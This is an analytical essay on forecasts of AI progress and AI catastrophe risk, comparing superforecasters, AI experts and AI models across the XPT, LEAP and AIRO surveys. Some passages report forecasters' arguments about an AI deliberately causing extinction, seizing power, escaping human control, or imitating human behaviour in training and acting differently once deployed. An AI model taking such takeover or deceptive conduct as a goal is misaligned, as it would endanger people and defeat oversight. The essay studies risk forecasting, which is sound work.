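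Climate technology advanced more slowly than either group had forecast. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

In all of these cases, superforecasters expected slower change than experts did. This made their forecasts more accurate than the experts' on hydrogen and carbon capture, but less accurate on AI. A forecaster could not have known from a general presumption of slow change alone which forecasts it would improve.

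The institute found correlations close to zero, none of them statistically significant, between participants' accuracy on the 38 short-run questions and their estimates of various risks by 2100. The most accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the least accurate. Short-run accuracy therefore did not show whose long-run estimates deserve more trust, as researchers had hoped it would.

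This result supports neither camp, and the test is weak. There were only 38 questions, many of them about closely related subjects, so luck affects individual scores enough to hide any modest relationship between skill and views on risk. More questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has written extensively about advanced AI, will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

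### What superforecasters now expect from AI

The accuracy study shows that superforecasters were too cautious about AI in 2022, but not whether they have learned from it. LEAP provides better evidence because the Forecasting Research Institute asked the same panelists the same question in LEAP's first survey, in the summer of 2025, and again in its eighth, in April and May 2026. Panelists estimated how much AI would matter to society by 2040, using a ten-level scale devised by Nate Silver on which credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10.

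Among people who answered both times, the average level that superforecasters expected rose by 0.39, from 7.50 to 7.89. The experts' average rose by 0.20, from 7.86 to 8.06, and the public's by only 0.07. The gap between superforecasters and experts fell from 0.36 to 0.17 in nine months. The most common view among superforecasters in 2025 was that AI would be the technology of a decade, but by 2026 it was that AI would be the technology of a century.

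This is clear evidence that superforecasters as a group responded to events, and more strongly than experts did. But most individuals changed their answers only a little. Across the panel, 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% rose and 11% fell by more than one level.

A change in the right direction can still be too small. Forecasters who use evidence well should not be able to predict which way they will next revise. If they expect to raise an estimate later, they should raise it now, as the skeptic at 0.000001% had to. If superforecasters revise upwards again in every survey, they were probably underreacting each time. A single revision over nine months can't show whether they are, but LEAP will run for three years and should provide several more.

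Superforecasters are also no longer more cautious than experts about AI's abilities. Assuming most LEAP panelists come to agree before 2100 that AGI exists, superforecasters expect that agreement around 2047 and experts expect it around 2050. In the XPT, superforecasters gave a later date than experts, although the definitions and many of the participants were different.

The LEAP question is also about the panel's opinion, which is slightly different from when AGI will exist. Someone might expect AGI in 2045 but think most of the panel would dispute for years that it had arrived. Readers have confused the two before. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised its first LEAP report after a critic pointed out an error involving a question of this type.

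Forecasts for particular tasks avoid this difficulty and show the same pattern. Panelists forecast when an AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037.

### Have their estimates of catastrophe risen?

LEAP's ninth survey, in May and June 2026, covered the harm that AI might cause. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance of a major harm event by the end of 2050, compared with 62% among experts and 35% among the public. Such an event must kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. Forecasters mostly expected the harm to come from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks.

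Superforecasters gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2031. Combined with the 70% chance of the event, that implies about an 18% chance by 2031. In 2023 the median skeptic had given a 3% chance that by 2030 an AI would kill more than 10,000 people or do more than $10 billion of damage within three days. The two forecasts aren't directly comparable, because the newer question sets a much lower threshold for deaths and a higher one for damage, but the newer forecast does show that superforecasters don't expect AI to stay harmless.

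The 70% figure is very weak evidence about extinction. A catastrophe that killed 10% of humanity would kill about 800 million people, 16 million times the number of deaths needed for a major harm event. Someone can expect AI to cause a deadly power grid failure and still be confident that people would contain the damage.

Superforecasters might expect an AI failure to make people safer. The median superforecaster gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. In their written reasons, some forecasters on the panel expected early disasters to force protective measures before any catastrophe could kill 10% of humanity. A superforecaster could therefore raise their estimates of AI's abilities, the harm it will do and the public response without changing their estimate of extinction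 risk.

The survey also included a direct question about a catastrophe caused by AI. The institute's summary gives the experts' medians but not the superforecasters', so the table has no 2026 figures that are directly comparable to the 2022 figures in its first row. The last row gives forecasts by AI models.

| AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
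| XPT AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| LEAP experts, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AI models, September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

It would be misleading to treat the difference between the XPT and LEAP forecasts as an update. In 2022, experts in the XPT gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. In 2026, experts in LEAP gave 5%, although AI had advanced faster than expected in between. The most likely explanation is that the institute surveyed different experts, and that those in the XPT were unusually worried.

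The same caution applies to superforecasters, since LEAP did not just re-invite the XPT's group. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), some of LEAP's superforecasters earned the title on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting website, but most qualified another way. To find out whether superforecasters have changed their minds about catastrophe, researchers would need to ask the same people the same question again, as LEAP did for AI's impact.

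The experts thought a catastrophe by 2100 would be five times as likely after rapid AI progress to 2030 as after slow progress. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. If superforecasters see the same link between progress and risk, their rising expectations of AI should have raised their estimates of catastrophe. If their estimates have stayed the same, they must think the link is weak or that something else, such as better safeguards, has offset it.

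The best before-and-after evidence on extinction itself, outside the XPT, is still the 2023 project, in which the skeptics' median barely changed. But that project ended more than three years before AI solved a Millennium problem. Wave 9's questions about deaths on a global scale were about catastrophe, which superforecasters in 2022 thought several times more likely than extinction.

### Would equally accurate forecasters agree with them?

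Another way to test the low estimates is to ask equally accurate forecasters who may not share the same assumptions. AI models now make a rough version of this test possible. In July 2026, one matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, a set of forecasting questions that the Forecasting Research Institute uses to test AI.

AI forecasting has also improved faster than many people expected. In 2023 the median skeptic gave only a 19% chance that by 2030 an AI would forecast better than a team of ten superforecasters. By early 2026 superforecasters had become the most optimistic group in LEAP about AI forecasting. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) quotes a LEAP summary in which the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028, but Good Judgment objects that the summary gives a very different picture from the full report.

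In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which regularly asks leading AI models about catastrophic risks. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports the first results, from four models. Their median forecast for the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 was 6%, about eight times the XPT superforecasters' 0.73% and three times the LEAP experts' 2%.

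So forecasters with about the same accuracy on ordinary questions can reach much higher estimates of catastrophe, which counts against the idea that forecasting skill naturally leads to low ones. But the models' estimates also varied. For 2050 they ranged from 1.5% (Anthropic's Opus 5) to 7.5% (OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra), and the lowest was below the LEAP experts' median.

The four models' estimates are also not independent. Two companies built all four models and trained them on much of the same writing, including many arguments about AI risk and probably many published estimates. Their 6% may partly reflect what worried people have written. Superforecasters' estimates have a similar problem because superforecasters are a small social group.

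The more basic difficulty is that nobody has tested humans or machines on questions like this one. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), which draws on conversations with people at the institute, describes several ways skill on ordinary questions might fail to carry over. Ordinary questions ask whether something will happen, such as a party winning an election, while conditional questions ask how likely one event is if another happens first. About a year earlier, the institute had found that AI models did significantly worse on conditional questions, and the experts Alexander spoke to thought the models were still behind the best superforecasters.

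Causal questions are harder still. A forecaster might think a catastrophe more likely after an AI safety law passes, even though the law helps, because governments tend to pass such laws when AI already looks dangerous. To judge the law's effect, the forecaster has to imagine the same world with and without it. Researchers can rarely check such judgments, because history happens only once. The institute is trying to get around this with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can return to a saved position, change one thing and play on to see the effect.

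Estimates of extinction risk depend heavily on conditional and causal judgments, such as what a very capable AI would do and whether people would stop it. The skeptics were also making conditional forecasts when they said what would change their minds. Their records on ordinary questions are therefore only indirect evidence that they would update by the right amount after a warning.

AI progress may be unusually hard to forecast, even on ordinary questions. Alexander writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year, although some experts dispute that this is a special problem. In the summer of 2026 those forecasters gave a 5% chance that an AI would solve a Millennium problem before the end of the year, and OpenAI published an AI's solution to one on 8 September.

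## How much of the low extinction estimates do these priors explain?

In the Forecasting Research Institute's surveys, superforecasters now expect AGI about as early as experts do. If their estimates of extinction are still much lower, something other than doubt about AGI's arrival must explain the difference. On a rough reading of the published forecasts, a belief that the world changes slowly could account for much of the gap between superforecasters and AI experts. The view that almost nothing could kill everyone accounts for less, and part of the gap seems to come from beliefs about what AI would do, which don't depend on a base rate.

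### If AGI arrives by 2070

One way to measure the effect of doubt about AGI is to remove it. The survey that followed the XPT asked participants to suppose that AGI had arrived by 2070, and this brought the two groups slightly closer together:

1. Without the assumption, the AI experts' median for extinction by 2100 was 2% and the superforecasters' was 0.225%, a ratio of 8.9.
2. With it, the medians were 6% and 1%, a ratio of 6.
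3. On a logarithmic scale, where every doubling counts equally, the gap is the logarithm of the ratio. It fell from 2.18 to 1.79.
4. The fall of 0.39 is 18% of the original gap, or roughly a fifth.

Comparing the estimates as ratios makes sense if forecasters reach them by multiplying probabilities, such as the chance that AGI arrives and the chance that it then kills everyone. In percentage points, the gap grew from 1.8 to 5.

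The figure of a fifth is uncertain because only 21 experts gave the first estimate and 23 the second, and because the superforecasters' 1% may be rounded. The assumption closed almost none of the gap if their real median was 0.7%, and more than a third of it if the median was 1.5%.

The wording also changed. The later survey asked for the probability of "human extinction" without defining it or specifying AI as the cause, so some people may have included every cause. The tournament's medians for extinction from any cause, 1% and 6%, were the same as the survey's figures. If people did include every cause, the assumption of AGI may not have raised anyone's estimate. The match could be a coincidence, since the tournament's 6% came from experts of all kinds.

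The superforecasters' fourfold rise is also odd given when they expected advanced AI. Someone who gives AGI an even chance of arriving by 2070 can at most double their estimate of extinction risk on learning that it will. A rise that large implies that they gave AGI no more than a 22.5% chance of arriving by then, yet superforecasters in the tournament had expected an advanced AI system by about 2060. The survey's definition of AGI, cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, was probably stricter than the tournament's definition of an advanced AI system.

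The survey also included a different assumption, that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year by 2070. Superforecasters again answered 1%, but the experts' median was only 3%. This assumption closes half of the gap between the two groups, compared with a fifth under the other one.

Neither assumption determines how quickly AI would improve, and speed seems to matter more than arrival. The Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's experts for the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100. They gave 2% after slow progress and 10% after rapid progress, close to the 2.13% from superforecasters and 12% from AI experts in the XPT. The figures for 2050 match almost as well.

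Changing the assumed speed therefore shifted one group of experts' forecasts by about as much as the two groups differed in 2022. A disagreement about speed could produce the whole gap in forecasts of catastrophe, but this doesn't prove that it did, because the XPT's experts were not assuming that AI would match the best humans by 2030, and superforecasters could have reached 2% for other reasons.

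### A longer horizon

If superforecasters expect the same dangers as experts but later, the gap should shrink when forecasters look further ahead. The survey after the XPT supports this. When participants assumed AGI by 2070 and forecast extinction by 2200 instead of 2100, the superforecasters' median tripled to 3%, while the experts' rose only from 6% to 7%. Together, the assumption and the extra century closed about three-fifths of the original gap.

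Rosenberg and colleagues looked much further ahead and asked about six bad outcomes. Three were extinction through human misuse of AI, through an AI's deliberate action, or as a side effect. The others were a halving of the population and a collapse in well-being caused either by misuse or by AI itself. The two groups nearly agreed on the total risk over 1,000 years (30% for the skeptics and 40% for the concerned group) but disagreed on its timing. The table converts their forecasts for each period into an annual risk, assuming a constant rate within the period.

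| Period | Skeptics | Per year | Concerned | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–2100 | 7.6% | 1 in 970 | 35% | 1 in 180 |
| 2100–2200 | 12% | 1 in 720 | 3% | 1 in 2,100 |
| 2200–3023 | 20% | 1 in 2,900 | 1% | 1 in 51,000 |

The concerned group's estimate of the risk of extinction before 2100 is 4.6 times the skeptics', but its estimate for the whole 1,000 years is only 1.3 times theirs. The gap seems to narrow because the concerned group's yearly risk falls by a factor of almost 300, as if humanity faced one dangerous transition and would be fairly safe after surviving it. The skeptics' yearly risk stays within a factor of four, much as it would for a hazard that never goes away.

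A prior that change comes slowly would lead forecasters to spread the risk evenly over time, and it fits the skeptics' median date of 2450 for AI displacing people as the main force in the world. But someone who had no idea when AI would become dangerous might also spread the risk evenly, without consulting any record of past change.

The agreement over 1,000 years is also looser than the totals suggest. The skeptics' medians for the three periods add up to almost 40%, not 30%, because different people supplied them. The two groups may also have feared different outcomes. For a large fall in well-being caused by human misuse of AI before 2100, the skeptics' median was 4%, twice the concerned group's. That outcome could make up about half of the skeptics' 7.6%. The 1,000-year figures cover all six outcomes together, so they can't show whether the groups' estimates of extinction would converge.

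### Less severe outcomes

For most harms short of extinction, the two groups' median forecasts for 2100 were within a factor of ten of each other, but their medians for extinction were much further apart.

| By 2100 | Skeptics | Concerned | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI deliberately causes extinction | 0.02% | 12% | 600 |
| AI causes extinction unintentionally | 0.01% | 3% | 300 |
| People use AI to cause extinction | 0.03% | 0.5% | 17 |
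| AI kills over 60% of humanity within five years | 1% | 32% | 32 |
| Misuse of AI causes a large fall in well-being | 4% | 2% | 0.5 |

A strong prior against extinction among the skeptics might help explain why extinction stands out, but it seems to explain less than half of the disagreement about deliberate extinction by AI. The reasons for that prior, humanity's survival and the difficulty of reaching everyone, apply whether a person or an AI is doing the killing. The prior should therefore lower the skeptics' estimates in the first three rows by similar factors. But the groups differed by a factor of 17 on misuse and 600 on deliberate killing by AI. On a logarithmic scale, the gap on misuse is 44% of the larger gap. The rest must come from beliefs about AI acting on its own.

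That share could be too low. Some concerned participants may have rated misuse as unlikely because they expected AI to escape human control before anyone could use it to kill everyone. Their 0.5% would then understate how easy they thought it would be to cause extinction.

Forecasts of 60% of humanity dying within five years give a separate estimate of how much the prospect of survivors contributes to the disagreement. The concerned group's probability for this event was 32 times the skeptics', while its probability of existential catastrophe was 167 times theirs (20% against 0.12%). On a logarithmic scale, about two-thirds of the gap over existential catastrophe was therefore already present in the forecasts of mass death. The calculation is approximate, because civilisation could collapse without so many people dying within five years.

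The XPT allows the same comparison for nuclear weapons:

| Ratio of experts' median to superforecasters' | AI | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a catastrophe by 2100 | 5.6 | 2 |
| Chance that a catastrophe ends in extinction | 1.4 | 3.7 |
| Chance of extinction by 2100 | 7.9 | 7.4 |

The belief that somebody would survive could explain about two-thirds of the gap between the groups' extinction estimates for nuclear risk, but only a sixth of the gap for AI. The ratio between the groups' estimates is similar for both risks, but the disagreements behind it differ. This weakens the case for a single prior, even though the Forecasting Research Institute found that people's estimates for different risks are correlated. A general sense that the world is safe or fragile might affect both sets of estimates, but a specific belief that humans would survive could not explain both gaps.

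### Explanations that need no base rate

Many skeptics doubted that an AI would want everyone dead. Gus thought it might be as happy doing pure mathematics. Ash pointed out that animal predators choose carefully when to attack, since violence is risky and uses energy. Blake wrote that "one need not defeat humanity to use it". Another skeptic fully expected a vastly superintelligent AI to take power, but thought it would have broadly human values because people would have trained it and its predecessors on human data.

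Stella, a concerned participant, replied that a system could imitate human behaviour in training without sharing the mental processes behind it, and then act quite differently in a new situation. Xander, also in the concerned group, thought an AI would need the Earth's resources most when it was starting to expand, so it would have little reason to leave people in control of them.

One of the skeptics' arguments about goals is a kind of prior. They reasoned that an AI could have a vast number of goals, only a few of which would benefit from human extinction. This makes such a goal improbable only if all the goals are about equally likely, much as Laplace's rule treats all rates as equally likely. The argument also assumes that few goals call for resources that people are using, which the concerned group denied.

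Gus gave a 15% chance that a superintelligent AI would seek extinction, which suggests that these doubts can lower the estimate by a factor of about seven compared with certainty that it would. Other doubts must lower it by a further factor of 30 to reach his 0.5% for existential catastrophe by 2100, such as doubt that superintelligence will exist by then or that it would succeed. Gus said that AI would need new conceptual breakthroughs and that superintelligence by 2100 was not inevitable.

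Distrust of theory is another possible explanation for the low estimates. Rosenberg and colleagues asked what would follow if, by 2030, most people who had thought carefully about alignment agreed on a theoretical solution that should work. Both groups gave this a 5% chance. It would lower the concerned group's median estimate of existential catastrophe from 25% to 2% but leave the skeptics' unchanged. The skeptics' estimate would halve, though, if corporate investment in AI fell to a quarter of its 2021 level.

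The skeptics' estimates depended more on the pace of AI development than on theoretical progress in controlling its goals. This contrast is less clear because the concerned group would choose the experts who judged whether that problem was solved, and the skeptics had little trust in those experts. But the skeptics also expected to raise their estimates about tenfold after certain real-world warning signs, which fits distrust of theory better than a fixed reliance on humanity's survival record.

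Some people may be unworried because they don't know the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey in which the AI experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. But the causation could run the other way, since worried people have more reason to read about safety. Unfamiliarity also doesn't explain the skeptics' low estimates in the adversarial collaboration well, because they studied the arguments for weeks, summarised them well and barely changed their estimates.

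Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for confirmation of their views when any embarrassing test is far off. This explanation needs no base rate either. But both findings behind it, the extreme long-range forecasts and the overestimates of other people's worry, concern the most worried participants. They may help explain why high estimates stayed high, but not why low ones were low, or at least not by much. People must also already have a view to confirm, and the same habit could preserve a status-quo prior or a belief in doom.

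If a lack of feedback were the main cause, people should disagree most about the most distant dates. On AI catastrophe, the gap between the XPT's skeptics and its concerned group did grow in percentage points, from 0.34 for 2030 to almost 10 for 2100, but the ratio between their forecasts shrank from 35 to less than 6. The two groups came closest on the 1,000-year forecasts, which nobody alive will see scored. Long-range forecasts may converge because both groups expect most dangers to arrive eventually, but the convergence still fits a disagreement about timing better than one caused by a lack of feedback.

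The participants' failure to converge during the debates does not show which of these explanations is right. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that participants began with different priors and got little new evidence from one another. In that position, both reasonable people and people who look only for evidence that confirms their views might stay far apart.

A low final estimate doesn't show whether the forecaster started with a low prior or found the evidence of risk weak. At the end of the project, the skeptics' median estimate of existential catastrophe was equivalent to odds of 1 to 832, and the concerned group's to odds of 1 to 4, a difference of a factor of 208. That gap could come entirely from different priors, entirely from different views of the evidence, or from a factor of about 14 in each. In practice the two are closely connected, because someone who dismisses theoretical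 arguments has little besides the prior to rely on.

### An experiment that varies the base rates

None of these studies deliberately gave different forecasters different base rates, and no published study appears to have done so for human extinction. The closest evidence comes from one concerned participant, who lowered their estimate after learning more about how often other species had died out after humans arrived. The XPT gave participants background material on AI that, according to one reader of the results, listed seven earlier estimates of the risk, four of them exactly 5%. But everyone received the same list, so nobody can tell how much it influenced their estimates.

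A better test would recruit both superforecasters and AI experts, and randomly divide each group:

1. Everyone forecasts extinction by 2100 from AI, nuclear war and asteroids, and names any reference class they used.
2. Half of each group reads about continuity, including humanity's long survival, failed predictions of doom and the slow spread of electricity. The other half reads an equally long and accurate text about disruption, including the species that died out after humans arrived and the sudden arrival of nuclear weapons.
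3. Within each half, a random half also reads the best available argument that AI would develop lethal goals. The rest read something unrelated.
4. Everyone forecasts again, this time adding AI catastrophes short of extinction and dates beyond 2100.

If base rates have a strong influence, the texts about continuity and disruption should make forecasts diverge on nuclear war as well as AI. The argument about lethal goals should affect only the AI forecasts, and a large effect would suggest that doubts about such goals had kept those forecasts low. People who mainly seek confirmation would respond to whichever text suited them and find fault with the other. Neither text contains new evidence about asteroids, so if the asteroid forecasts also moved, participants might just be giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

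If people's revisions typically vary by a factor of about three, researchers would need about 44 superforecasters in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a twofold difference between the halves. That is 88 in all, and the XPT had 89. Researchers could test the effect of the argument about goals on the same people, since half of them would read it, but detecting smaller effects or interactions between the texts would take many more participants.

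A more serious problem is that superforecasters already know humanity has never gone extinct, so reminding them might not change their estimates, even if those estimates depend heavily on that fact. Researchers could get around this by also asking about an invented planet whose inhabitants are about to build machines more capable than themselves. They would tell some participants that the species had survived for 2,000 years and others two million. With everything else the same, any difference between the two groups' forecasts would show how much weight participants gave to a survival record. They might still reason differently about the Earth.

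Researchers could first run a cheap trial of the study on AI models. Alexander writes that hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. The models in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) produce new forecasts every week, for many dates and levels of severity. These models normally search the web, so researchers would have to turn off web search to keep them from finding the base rates meant for the other half. Many of these base rates would also be in the models' training data, which makes the invented planet more useful for them too. The trial could reveal badly designed questions before the study began, but only human participants could show what lowers superforecasters' estimates.
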